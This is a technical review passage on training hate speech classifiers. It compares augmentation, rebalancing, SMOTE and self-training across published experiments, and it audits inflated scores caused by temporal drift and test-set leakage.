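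In November 2019, the classifier trained only on older comments had an F1 of 0.655, compared with 0.693 for the other classifier. In March 2020, the scores fell to 0.525 and 0.642. The pandemic had begun, and "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the March and April comments. Both classifiers used counts of words and word pairs, so they could not learn anything about a word missing from their training comments.

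F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the researchers trained on one four-month block and tested on a later one, but it fell little or not at all when they tested on an earlier block. They suggest this is because old stories stay in circulation, so newer comments still contain much of the older vocabulary.

Pretrained models also lose accuracy when tested on posts newer than their training data. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of splitting five datasets. The random split mixes old and new posts in both the training and test sets, while the chronological split uses the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for RoBERTa on the English datasets and BERT on the others.

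| Dataset | Period | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian tweets on immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Chinese posts, sexism only | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English tweets (Founta and co-workers) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |

Longer periods mostly brought larger drops. The Chinese set is the exception, perhaps because it covers a single subject.

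Changes in language may not explain all of the 17-point drop on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Nearly all the racist tweets in that set came from one author, so a random split would put some of that author's tweets in training and some in the test. The classifier could then score well by recognising the author, and a chronological split might take that help away. The newer tweets were not harder in themselves, since a general language model that had not trained on the dataset scored 71.5 on them and 64.3 on the random test set. A version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 other collections of hateful and toxic text scored 74.7 on the newer tweets, better than the ordinary version, but its score still dropped by 13 points.

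The experiment in *Time of your hate* (Florio, Basile and Patti, 2020) is the most relevant to augmentation. An Italian version of BERT was trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017. According to Justen and colleagues, it lost 0.227 in F1 over six months of later test data, while an older kind of classifier lost 0.284. In Jin and colleagues' summary, adding posts from close to the test period improved the results greatly, but simply adding more posts did not. If more real posts from the wrong period fail to help, copies of them are unlikely to help either.

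#### Two results that look stronger than they are

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) contains 1,000 labelled Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. A model trained on tweets from all ten years reached a macro-F1 of 79.0, while models trained and tested on a single year averaged between 63.5 and 67.7. The mixture of years may have helped, but the all-years model also had ten times as much data. Another model, trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023, scored 81 to 91 on tweets from 2020 to 2022 and only 57 to 65 on those from 2013 to 2015. These early tweets are older than the model's training data, but they also seem harder to classify in general. GPT-5, which the researchers did not train on any of these tweets, scored 51 to 60 on the early years and 91 on 2022.

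*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers interpret this as models relying on older word meanings, such as taking "gammon" to mean ham when it has become a political insult.

A change in the mix of posts would produce the same pattern. The small model FLAN-T5-small never correctly flagged a post, so its F1 on harmless posts depends almost entirely on their share of the data. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about half to about 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's published scores work out to a recall of about 81% in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% to 36% of harmless posts.

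### Why altered old posts lack new terms

Some new hateful terms are existing words that have gained a new meaning. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 English words that have taken on a hateful or derogatory sense and kept a harmless one. "Snowflake" is also a political insult, and "ratchet" is both a tool and a slur against women.

Altering an old post is a poor way to obtain such a term:

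- A thesaurus program offers only the synonyms that its compilers recorded, and few dictionaries list a coded insult while it is still spreading.
- A model that fills in blanked words can suggest a coded term only if its own training text used the word that way.
- Back-translation tends towards standard phrasing, which takes a post further from current slang.
- A recent language model may know the term, but an instruction to keep the post's meaning gives it no reason to use it, and it knows nothing of terms that arose after its training text ends.

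Someone could add the new term to the prompt, but they would first have to learn it from new posts or from people who read them. The training data would also need harmless posts that use the term. If "snowflake" appears only in altered hateful posts, the classifier may flag weather forecasts, just as it may come to flag every mention of "deaf".

Even ordinary new words can change a model's answer. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 Reddit sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined synonym. Six of the 20 models gave the original and altered sentences different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%.

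Hateful allusions can contain no word that signals hate. Bokaei and colleagues describe a tweet that asks Iranian clerics what colour of rope they would like, which is a call to hang them. Their best model missed it. Its F1 was about 84 out of 100 on openly hateful tweets and below 10 on indirect ones, even with training data from every year. Augmenting the data with synonyms for "rope" would not help a classifier that lacks the background.

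The labels on old posts also reflect old moderation decisions. Justen and colleagues distinguish changes in what people write from changes in what moderators reject. If a platform tightens its rules, a post it once allowed may now count as hateful, and every copy of that post repeats the outdated label.

Copying old posts can shrink the share of newly collected ones. Suppose the moderation team adds 20 recent hateful posts to its 80 older ones, making 20% of the hateful class recent. If it then adds ten copies of each older post, the recent share falls to 2.2%. Copying or weighting the recent posts instead keeps their share up, but the class still has only 20 distinct recent posts.

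### Signs that copies have stopped helping

The check that takes the least compute requires no training. The team can make copies in batches and count how many new three-word sequences each batch adds. When a batch adds few, the method has run out of new wordings for these originals, and more copies will only change the originals' weight in training.

A second check is to train the classifier on the originals alone and have it label the copies. If it labels nearly all of them correctly and with confidence, training on them will add little. The copies it gets wrong are worth reading by hand, because each either contains wording the classifier needed to learn or no longer fits its label.

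The team should also test the number of copies on held-out real posts, with exact copies as the comparison. It might try one, two, four, eight and sixteen copies per original and stop where the score levels off or where altered copies no longer beat exact ones. The scores will be noisy with so little data. If the team sets aside 20 hateful posts, each one changes recall by five points, so the team needs to repeat the test with different random splits before trusting a small gain.

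Outdated data needs a different check because a random split can hide it. The team can label a few hundred posts from the latest month and compare the classifier's score on them with its score on the usual test set, keeping the share of hateful posts the same in both. It can also list words that are frequent in the latest month but absent from its training posts, as Justen and colleagues did with "corona". If the score on recent posts is falling and the list is growing, the team should spend its time labelling new posts. Justen and colleagues suggest retraining regularly, dropping the oldest data, and having moderators first label the posts about which the classifier is least certain.

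## Experiments on rebalancing hateful and harmless examples

The moderation team plans to add 840 altered copies to its hateful class and none to its harmless class. Few published experiments do exactly that. Some researchers enlarge both classes equally, others enlarge the whole dataset, and a few replace it. They also use different baselines. Balancing alone makes a classifier flag more posts, so higher recall on hateful posts is weak evidence that the new wording helped unless the researchers also compared it with exact copies, class weights or a lower threshold.

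### An early gain and where it came from

Rizos, Hemker and Schuller (2019) reported a large early gain from augmentation in *Augment to Prevent*. They used 24,783 tweets that Davidson and co-workers had sorted into hateful (5.7%), offensive (77.4%) and neither. Their classifiers were convolutional and recurrent networks that took ready-made word vectors (lists of numbers that place similar words close together) as input. Without augmentation, the best classifier had a macro-F1 of 68.8 out of 100 and found 21.1% of the hateful tweets. With augmentation, it reached 74.1 and found 49.6%.

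They tried three methods. One replaced words with others that had similar vectors and the same part of speech. Another trained a small network on the tweets of each class and used it to generate new ones. The third kept the same words but shifted and stretched them within each tweet's input sequence, which had a fixed length, with zeros filling the unused places.

The shifting accounted for nearly all of the gain, reaching 73.6 by itself. Replacing words raised macro-F1 by 0.3 and 1.0 points with two sets of word vectors and lowered it by 3.3 and 22.7 points with two others. The newly written tweets lowered it every time, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

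Longer training may explain part of the gain from shifting, which can't come from new wording because the words stay the same. In each training pass, Rizos and colleagues used every tweet in the smallest class and drew equally many from the others, so enlarging the hateful class probably lengthened each pass. They had no baseline trained on exact copies to test this. Shifting is also of little use for BERT and related models, which normally ignore padding.

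The gain did not carry over to two smaller datasets of racist and sexist tweets. In one, about 82 of 6,310 tweets were racist, and half of the data went into training, so the network had roughly 41 racist examples to learn from. Its macro-F1 was 31.7 without augmentation and between 31.2 and 31.7 with it, while a program that always answers "neither" would score about 30.9. The network had learned almost nothing about the rare classes, and augmentation did not help. The moderation team's 80 posts are closer to this case than to the large dataset.

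### Altered copies against six repetitions

Marivate and Sefara (2019), in *Improving short text classification through global augmentation methods*, ran a fairer test of new wording. They trained on 2,000 tweets from the Davidson collection plus five altered copies of each. The baseline used six identical copies of each tweet, so both training sets were the same size.

None of the methods beat the repetitions on this dataset. The changes in accuracy, as Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) report them in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, were:

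| Method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixup (blending two examples and their labels) | 0.0 |
| Replacing words with ones that have similar vectors | −0.3 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | −0.8 |
| Back-translation | −2.3 |

The same kinds of methods raised accuracy by up to 0.4 points on news and 0.5 on positive and negative tweets. Marivate and Sefara suspect that translation systems work poorly on the language of social media.

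These figures are second-hand, and Leite and colleagues are not always exact. They give the average effect of the tweets generated by Rizos's network as −4 points, but the published scores average about −1. The experiment also enlarged every class equally and measured accuracy, which depends little on a class that makes up 5.7% of the data. Its results therefore give some evidence about the effect of wording but none about the effect of balancing the classes.

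Leite and colleagues also describe a test by Mosolova and co-workers, who replaced words with synonyms in toxic comments. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The replacements raised the AUC by 3.7 and 5.1 points on two test sets for a network that built words up from single characters, but lowered it slightly on both for a network that started from word vectors. Word vectors already place synonyms near each other, so the second network had less to learn from the replacements.

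### A few hundred originals

Most reported successes with hateful text involve very small training sets. Juuti and co-workers (2020) added texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and improved results when labelled data was very scarce. *Enhanced Offensive Language Detection Through Data Augmentation* (2020) also used a GPT-2 generator and raised BERT's F1 by 11% when BERT trained on 1% of the dataset. Words typical of each class guided the generator, and according to Casula and Tonelli, those words came from the entire dataset. If so, the augmented classifier benefited from labels outside the 1%.

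Casula and Tonelli (2023) give that account in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, where they tested such claims more broadly. They took 500 or 2,000 labelled posts from each of four English datasets and added 2,000 texts generated by GPT-2. Half of the posts and half of the generated texts were offensive, so the class ratio did not change and any gain had to come from the added texts or the longer training. They tried four ways of telling GPT-2 which label to write for, and they filtered the texts with a classifier, as in their later study. For comparison, they added 2,000 exact copies of the original posts instead. The table gives the macro-F1 of RoBERTa, averaged over ten runs, with the range across the four ways of prompting.

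| Dataset | Originals | Nothing added | Exact copies | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on three disputed topics | 500 | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.692–0.716 |
| Tweets (Founta and co-workers) | 500 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.909–0.913 |
| Posts with social bias | 500 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.762–0.771 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 500 | 0.797 | 0.865 | 0.838–0.855 |
| Tweets on three disputed topics | 2,000 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.769–0.773 |
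| Tweets (Founta and co-workers) | 2,000 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.910–0.915 |
| Posts with social bias | 2,000 | 0.813 | 0.810 | 0.811–0.814 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 2,000 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.891–0.897 |

With 500 original examples, exact copies beat every kind of generated text on three of the four datasets. With 2,000, no method helped by more than half a point.

The length of training probably explains much of this, as it did in the Copy experiment on general text. Every classifier made three passes over its training data, with 32 texts per update. Setting aside a fifth of the 500 posts for validation left 400, or 39 updates in all. Adding 2,000 texts raises that to 225. The classifiers with 2,000 originals got about 171 updates with nothing added, and extra texts no longer gave them an advantage. Casula and Tonelli did not test training the baseline for longer. They suggest a different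 reason, that copying strengthens the link between the offensive label and particular words that several datasets share, and both explanations could be true.

Casula and Tonelli advise against using generated texts for this task in setups like theirs. However, GPT-2 was already an old model by then, and their 2024 study found F1 gains of over 10% for some targeted groups (origin, religion and disability).

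### Six classifiers on four datasets

A study from Monash University in March 2026, *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, comes closest to the team's plan because it enlarged only the smaller class. It used four datasets:

- 34,183 tweets from extremist groups in the United States, of which 8,188 (24%) carry the label "implicit hate".
- 55,111 posts from Reddit and Gab, a far-right social network, 36% of them hateful.
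- 10,944 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, 11% of them hateful.
- A merged set of about 54,680 texts from the other three.

The six classifiers were Delta TF-IDF, which weights words by how well they separate the classes; DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3; and two large language models, Google's Gemma-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The neural classifiers trained for ten passes over 80% of each dataset. The added copies combined EDA's edits with typing errors, restructured sentences and paraphrases that had to pass a similarity check. The program left hateful words and names of groups unchanged.

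Training on altered copies mostly hurt the five pretrained models on the Gab and Reddit, Stormfront, and merged datasets. Macro-F1 fell in 13 of the 15 comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one, with an average change of −1.7 points. The word-counting classifier improved on every dataset, but its 98.2% accuracy on Stormfront is too high to accept without checking the test data. The results on the implicit-hate tweets were harder to interpret because accuracy fell for all five pretrained models, while macro-F1 rose for DistilBERT, Gemma-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

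#### How accuracy can fall while macro-F1 rises

The study does not report how many tweets each model flagged, but one can calculate this from the accuracy and macro-F1 if 24% of the test tweets are hateful, as in the whole dataset. The counts below are for 1,000 test tweets.

| Classifier and training data | Hateful tweets flagged, of 240 | Harmless tweets flagged, of 760 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
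|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, originals | 12 | 78 | 69.4% | 0.444 |
| DistilBERT, with altered copies | 159 | 368 | 55.1% | 0.525 |
| gpt-oss-20b, originals | 14 | 17 | 75.7% | 0.483 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with altered copies | 45 | 99 | 70.6% | 0.527 |

Before augmentation, DistilBERT and gpt-oss-20b labelled nearly every tweet harmless. Afterwards, DistilBERT caught 147 more hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 290 more harmless ones. This added a net 143 errors per 1,000 tweets, so accuracy fell by 14.3 points. Macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, rose. The F1 on hateful tweets increased from 0.07 to 0.41, while the F1 on harmless tweets fell from 0.82 to 0.64. The results for gpt-oss-20b changed in the same way, but by less.

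Neither measure shows whether the classifiers got better at recognising hate. gpt-oss-20b flagged more tweets, but its AUC rose only from 0.518 to 0.529, so it could still barely tell hateful tweets from harmless ones. Lowering its threshold would probably have had much the same effect. DistilBERT's AUC rose much more, from 0.400 to 0.620, but something may have gone wrong in the baseline run, because an AUC below 0.5 means that the model tended to give harmless tweets the higher scores. Flagging tweets at random with 50% probability would give a macro-F1 of about 0.46, higher than DistilBERT's baseline, and never flagging any would give an accuracy of 76%, higher than any in the table.

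Gains over such weak baselines are poor evidence that altered copies help. The losses on the other datasets are more convincing because the pretrained models had learned those tasks well, with macro-F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.91 before augmentation. However, most of the losses are small and the study used a single random split of the data, so the overall direction of the results is more reliable than any one figure.

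### SMOTE and class weights on text

The Monash study also tried a common alternative to altered copies, SMOTE, together with class weights. SMOTE was designed for tables of numbers. It takes an example x of the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours from the same class, x′, and creates a new point between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Creating a new example between two existing ones makes sense for measurements such as age or blood pressure, but text has to be converted to numbers first. If each post is represented by its word counts, the point halfway between "they can't teach" and "they can't drive" has one "they", one "can't", half a "teach" and half a "drive". A classifier that uses word counts can train on that point, but BERT can't, because its input is a sequence of words and no sequence contains half a word.

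The Monash researchers computed SMOTE points from 1,000 weighted counts of words and word pairs. They then used cosine similarity to map the points back to samples that the neural models could take as input. This appears to mean choosing the most similar real post, which would make the method a form of oversampling, like the one in Inoshita's benchmark that reuses real texts.

On the three datasets other than the implicit-hate tweets, SMOTE with class weights lowered the macro-F1 of the five pretrained models by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for altered copies. Neither method improved on training with the original data.

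Results on the implicit-hate tweets were again mixed. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 48.8% and its macro-F1 from 0.480 to 0.396, and both scores also fell for DistilBERT and DeBERTaV3. Macro-F1 rose for the two large models. For gpt-oss-20b it reached 0.566, higher than with altered copies, and AUC rose from 0.518 to 0.564.

The study never tested class weights alone, so it's unclear how much of this came from SMOTE. The combination may also have corrected the imbalance twice. If SMOTE made the classes equal and the researchers then calculated the weights from the original proportions, each hateful tweet would have counted about three times as much as a harmless one in an already balanced set. That would push a weak classifier towards flagging almost everything, which could explain the collapse in accuracy. The paper itself attributes the collapse to noise in the synthetic samples.

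### Open insults and veiled ones

Explicit hate attacks a group openly, often with slurs or threats. Implicit hate relies on irony, insinuation or coded terms, so each word may be harmless by itself. The Monash study calls its implicit-hate tweets its hardest dataset, citing baseline accuracies of 65.5% to 75.7%, against 89.7% to 93.2% on Stormfront. Accuracy exaggerates the gap, because a program that labels every Stormfront sentence harmless would be 89% accurate. But the gap is also large in macro-F1, with every model below 0.5 on the implicit-hate tweets and the pretrained models between 0.73 and 0.82 on Stormfront.

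Casula and Tonelli's explanation for why copying helps with offensive posts probably also explains why it helps less with implicit hate. If copies work partly by strengthening the link between a label and a few typical words, they need posts that share those words, and veiled attacks share fewer of them. Seeing one insinuation eleven times does little to help a classifier recognize another that uses different words.

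Altering posts can make their labels wrong. Leite and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of offensive text, used them to label ordinary tweets, then altered the tweets and labelled them again. The label changed for 23% to 24% of the tweets, whether they were altered with synonyms, word swaps or back-translation. The tweet "Maybe I dont respect all women" became "Maybe I respect dont women all", and the classifier no longer labelled it offensive. Back-translation often replaced a strong swear word with "damn" or "hell".

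Some of these changes are the classifier's mistakes, not real changes of label, and training on such copies could make the classifier more consistent. The researchers also changed 30% of the words in the synonym and swap conditions, far more than Wei and Zou recommend. Still, there are enough errors to matter. A list of protected words, like the one in the Monash study, would prevent the swear-word substitutions but do little to preserve the meaning of an insinuation that contains no offensive word, as Leite and colleagues acknowledge.

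The amount of original data also matters. Even the Stormfront training set, which had the fewest hateful examples in the Monash study, had about 950, and altered copies lowered the macro-F1 of every pretrained model there. The best results for added texts come from sets of a few hundred, though exact copies usually did as well or better there. Most experiments with pretrained models started from more hateful posts than the team's 80, but Juuti and co-workers tested BERT with only about 25 threatening comments as its rare class.

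### Real posts with guessed labels

Leite and colleagues mainly tested self-training, another way to enlarge a dataset. A classifier trains on the labelled posts and then labels a large unlabelled collection. The program keeps only the posts labelled with at least 80% confidence, discards enough of the larger class to make the two classes equal, and trains the classifier again on the combined data. Self-training adds real posts with new vocabulary, though some of their labels will be wrong.

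Leite and colleagues used 365,456 tweets and ran four rounds, including the first classifier, with five pretrained models. Self-training raised macro-F1 for every model on both datasets, by up to 1.5 points. They also tried variants that added one altered copy of each newly labelled tweet. The best variant beat plain self-training in three of the ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in six, by margins often no larger than the variation between runs. Back-translation was never the best method, even though it added the most new vocabulary. They report that Santos and co-workers (2022) also found no gain from back-translation in self-training, working in Portuguese.

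Self-training suits a moderation team, which usually has plenty of unlabelled posts. But it depends on the first classifier, and one trained on 80 hateful posts will find mainly hate that resembles those posts. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a sample of 365,456 would contain about 1,060 hateful ones. Leite and colleagues targeted offensive language in general, which is far more common.

### Replacing a dataset with rewritten posts

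Casula and colleagues rewrote datasets to protect users' privacy and also tested how well the rewritten data trains a classifier. They had a small version of Llama 2 produce at least nine versions of each post from two English datasets, either paraphrasing it or making it more informal. They discarded versions that were too close to the original or whose label a classifier did not confirm, picked one of the rest at random for each post, and trained RoBERTa on the rewritten posts alone.

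| Training data | Posts | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on disputed topics, originals | 2,161 | 0.779 | 0.661 |
| The same, paraphrased | 1,444 | 0.779 | 0.680 |
| The same, made informal | 1,557 | 0.783 | 0.684 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, originals | 3,013 | 0.791 | 0.540 |
| The same, paraphrased | 2,435 | 0.787 | 0.629 |
| The same, made informal | 2,587 | 0.793 | 0.606 |

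RoBERTa performed as well when trained on the rewritten posts as on the originals, and it transferred better to the other dataset. The researchers think that rewriting removes words that happen to mark abuse in only one collection. In the disputed-topic tweets, which cover the 2020 US election, "CHEATER" was one of the five words most typical of abuse. After paraphrasing, the list included "person", "individual" and "idiot".

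This result is more favorable to altered copies than those of most of the other experiments, but the copies replaced the originals, so it does not show what adding them would do. The filter also had an advantage not visible in the rewritten posts, because it had trained on all the originals, including those left out of the rewritten set. The filter left a third of the disputed-topic tweets with no usable paraphrase, nearly always because the classifier gave the new version a different label. Human annotators had also disagreed about many of these tweets. A team that multiplied its posts this way would end up with many copies of the clear cases and few or none of the doubtful ones.

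### Generating varied posts

For PersonaHate, published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked their eight language models for positive and negative remarks about each of the 34 groups. Six automatic judges voted on each text, and a text was labelled hateful if at least four voted that it was. Only 13.9% of the 791,283 texts were labelled hateful, although half of the requests had asked for negative views. For the three commercial models, the share was about 4%. Labelling texts by what the prompt asked for would therefore have put many texts that were not hateful in the hateful class.

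They drew 67,452 texts from this pool, half of them hateful, with up to 1,000 of each kind per group. DeBERTa-v3, trained on these texts alone, had an average F1 of 77.5 out of 100 on four outside datasets. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector trained on 13 English hate speech datasets, scored 78.5, and further training on the generated texts raised it to 79.0. The generated texts also raised Llama 3.1 8B from 70.7 to 78.4. DeBERTa-v3 scored 88.9 on the one outside dataset that is itself machine-written, and between 70.9 and 78.8 on the other three.

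The experiment most relevant to the team's plan tested variety. DeBERTa-v3 averaged 72.6 with 2,000 texts from eight models about all 34 groups, and 72.4 with 10,000 texts from one model about five groups, so the more varied set did as well with a fifth of the texts. Using all 67,452 texts raised the score by only another five points. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their texts with exact or altered copies, so this result can't be used to rank the methods, but it suggests that adding more texts of the same kind soon stops helping.

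The researchers also tested the pipeline on hate that arose after most datasets were collected, such as abuse over masks and the war in Ukraine. Training on 540 generated texts about six such topics raised the overall F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.0 to 76.7 and that of Cardiff-RoBERTa from 61.1 to 72.7. The prompts had to name the topics, and the researchers did not compare these results with training on 540 real posts.

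### What a score on the same dataset cannot show

Most of these gains and losses were measured on test posts from the same collection as the training posts. The two sets share search terms, time period and annotators, so a classifier can score well by learning patterns specific to that collection. In Casula and Tonelli's 2023 experiment, RoBERTa trained on 500 of the Founta tweets scored 0.904 on other tweets from that set and 0.540 on the posts with social bias. Scores for ready-made detectors also vary by dataset. Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 90.8 for Cardiff-RoBERTa on the Davidson tweets and 68.8 on Measuring Hate Speech.

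Some of the drop in a classifier's score between datasets comes from their different definitions of hate, not from a flaw in the classifier. Even so, a one-point gain on the original dataset is weak evidence of how well the classifier will do on a platform's own posts.

A classifier's score can also rise even though it makes more errors of one kind. Casula and Tonelli tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each probe one known weakness. With 500 original examples, adding either exact copies or generated texts made the classifiers better at finding hate that contains slurs but worse at recognising harmless uses of the same words, such as "The Q in LGBTQ stands for queer". An ordinary test set with few such harmless sentences would show the improvement but little of the decline.

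Precision would also be far lower on a platform than on a test set. If the Monash version of DistilBERT trained with altered copies kept its error rates on 10,000 ordinary tweets, 29 of them hateful, it would flag 19 of the hateful tweets and about 4,800 harmless ones.

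## Audits of evaluation: copies in the test data

A test score shows how a classifier will do on new posts only if the test posts are new to it. If the moderation team augments its hateful posts before splitting the data into training and test sets, versions of the same post end up in both, and the classifier can score well by memorizing. Researchers call this leakage.

### The leak in the 1,000 posts

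With 840 copies added to its 80 hateful posts, the team has 1,840 texts, half of them hateful. Suppose it then moves a random 20% into the test set. About 184 of the 368 test texts will be hateful, and each will be one of 11 or 12 versions of the same post. A typical hateful test text will have eight or nine other versions in the training set. For a post with 11 versions, the chance that the other ten all land in the test set too is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

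If the copies are exact, a program that flags only texts identical to a hateful training example would catch practically every hateful test text and almost never flag a harmless one, because the team copied no harmless posts. Its F1 would be close to 1, but on new posts it would catch only reposts. If the copies are altered, the program has to look for very similar texts instead, which is easy when a text and its copies differ by a word or two.

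The scores are most misleading for the rarest group. If the team makes 230 versions of its one post about older people, about 46 of them end up in the test set. The team could then report near-perfect recall on hate against older people even though it collected only one example.

Balancing the test set also raises the score of a classifier that has memorised nothing. The classifier from the first section had a hate-class F1 of 0.56 on the natural class mix. On a test set that is half hateful, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.74.

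### Two leading detectors, corrected

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, wanted to know how well the two best-scoring detectors for Twitter worked on other data. Both had reported F1 scores of 93 or 94 out of 100 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which are labelled "racist", "sexist" or "neither". From the published code, they found that both had let test data into training.

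Agrawal and Awekar (2018) tripled the hateful tweets in the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. They credited oversampling with raising F1 from about 70 to more than 90. Arango and colleagues reran the procedure unchanged and got a macro-F1 of 94.5. When they split the data first and tripled only the hateful tweets in the training set, the score fell to 79.6. F1 fell from 95.4 to 75.0 on racist tweets and from 94.6 to 75.5 on sexist ones, but only from 93.4 to 88.3 on the uncopied tweets, as one would expect if the network had memorized the copies. Arango and colleagues did not run the network without oversampling, so their experiment cannot show whether oversampling only the training tweets helped.

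Badjatiya and co-workers (2017) used their test tweets in training, though they had not copied any tweets. They trained a neural network on every tweet and its label, including those later used for testing, to get a list of numbers for each word. They then trained another classifier on those numbers. When Arango and colleagues computed the numbers from the training tweets alone, macro-F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

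Augmentation can also leak test labels into training even when the test set contains no copies. This happens if a label-aware word model, a list of words typical of each class or a filter that checks labels is built from the whole dataset, including the test data. The GPT-2 generator whose guiding words reportedly came from an entire dataset may be an example.

| Macro-F1 of the two detectors | Badjatiya and co-workers | Agrawal and Awekar |
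|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak removed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Tested on another tweet collection | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |

Macro-F1 fell below 80, but scores that weight every tweet equally stayed at 80.7 and 84.3. The last two rows use two labels, hateful or not, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. The other collection held 9,000 tweets about immigrants and women, and a program that always answered "not hateful" would have scored 36.7 on it. Both detectors found only about 13% of its hateful tweets.

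In one example, Arango and colleagues underestimate how much a detector can gain by recognising copies. They calculate that if a program triples every hateful tweet and then draws a 15% test set, a given hateful tweet has a 38% chance of appearing in both the training and test data. They conclude that looking up copies would find 38% of the hateful test tweets and give an average F1 of 66. But the 38% is a share of all hateful tweets, including those with no copy in the test set, which cannot affect the score. A hateful tweet in the test set has a copy in training with probability 1 − 0.15², or about 98%, so looking up copies would give a macro-F1 of about 99.

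#### Authors as a second leak

Removing the copies did not make the detectors work on tweets by new people. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and a rule that only recognised those two accounts would have reached a macro-F1 of 87. When Arango and colleagues put all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, the detectors found 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful ones. Part of that drop probably has other causes. Hateful tweets made up 33% to 66% of the three test sets but about 30% of the training sets, and separating prolific authors also changed the topics.

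They then capped each author at 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from the Davidson collection. The new training set was half the size, but F1 on hateful tweets in the other collection rose from 21.1 to 52.8 for one detector and from 21.6 to 62.3 for the other. Macro-F1 rose by only four and seven points, because both detectors also flagged many more harmless tweets. Still, the detectors did better when trained on fewer posts from more people, and augmentation can't add people because it only alters existing posts.

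Pitsilis (2022), in *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks*, used the corrected scores as baselines and warned that only the training set should be oversampled. The new detector scored 93.5 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets but 54.9 on another collection, and Pitsilis suggests the prolific authors as a possible reason. The second score was only 31.3 before Pitsilis removed usernames, retweet marks and similar symbols from the test tweets. In the training data those symbols appeared mainly in sexist tweets, so the detector had apparently learned to treat them as signs of hate.

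### Cross-validation and how common the error is

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. This guards against a lucky split, but if they copy examples before dividing the data, copies of the same example end up in different folds, and all ten tests include text close to the training data. According to a survey of SMOTE by Intharah and colleagues, Santos and co-workers showed in 2018 that oversampling before cross-validation inflates results. If SMOTE is applied first, a training example may be built partly from a test example.

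According to the same survey, Vandewiele and co-workers found more than 20 studies on predicting preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling. Intharah and colleagues then checked how common the mistake is. Of the 110 applied papers they examined in full, 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, 41 had resampled only the training data and 23 did not report which they had done. Adjusted for the number of papers in each period, the estimated share with the leak is 37%, with no clear decline over time. In 46 papers, the scores came from resampled test data. Most of this work uses tables of measurements, so the rate for text may differ.

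The size of the inflation varies. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) placed duplicate records in both the training and test data and found that AUC rose by 4.8 points on one data table and 3.6 on another. The increase was limited when a classifier already scored close to 1. Leakage is not limited to oversampling. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a catalogue by Kapoor and Narayanan of 294 papers in 17 fields with some form of leakage.

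### Checking a score of 98.2%

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal a problem that a paper does not mention. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, a Monash study, reports that altered copies raised its word-counting classifier's accuracy on Stormfront sentences from 89.7% to 98.2%, and its macro-F1 from 0.558 to 0.982, matching the accuracy.

Only 1,196 of the 10,944 sentences are hateful, or 10.9%. In 1,000 sentences with this mix, 109.3 are hateful and 890.7 harmless, and an accuracy of 98.2% allows 18 errors. Write H for the hateful sentences the classifier gets right, N for the harmless ones it gets right and E for all errors. Then

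macro-F1 = ½ × [2H/(2H + E) + 2N/(2N + E)].

An error costs more in the smaller class, so the score is highest when all 18 errors are harmless sentences wrongly flagged. H is then 109.3 and N is 872.7, and the two F1 scores are

218.6/236.6 = 0.924 and 1,745.4/1,763.4 = 0.990.

Their average is 0.957, so a macro-F1 of 0.982 is impossible without an accuracy of about 99.3%. The cleaned version of the dataset that de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) describe in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* has 1,119 hateful sentences among 9,916. Using those counts raises the maximum only to 0.958, so the class counts do not explain the discrepancy.

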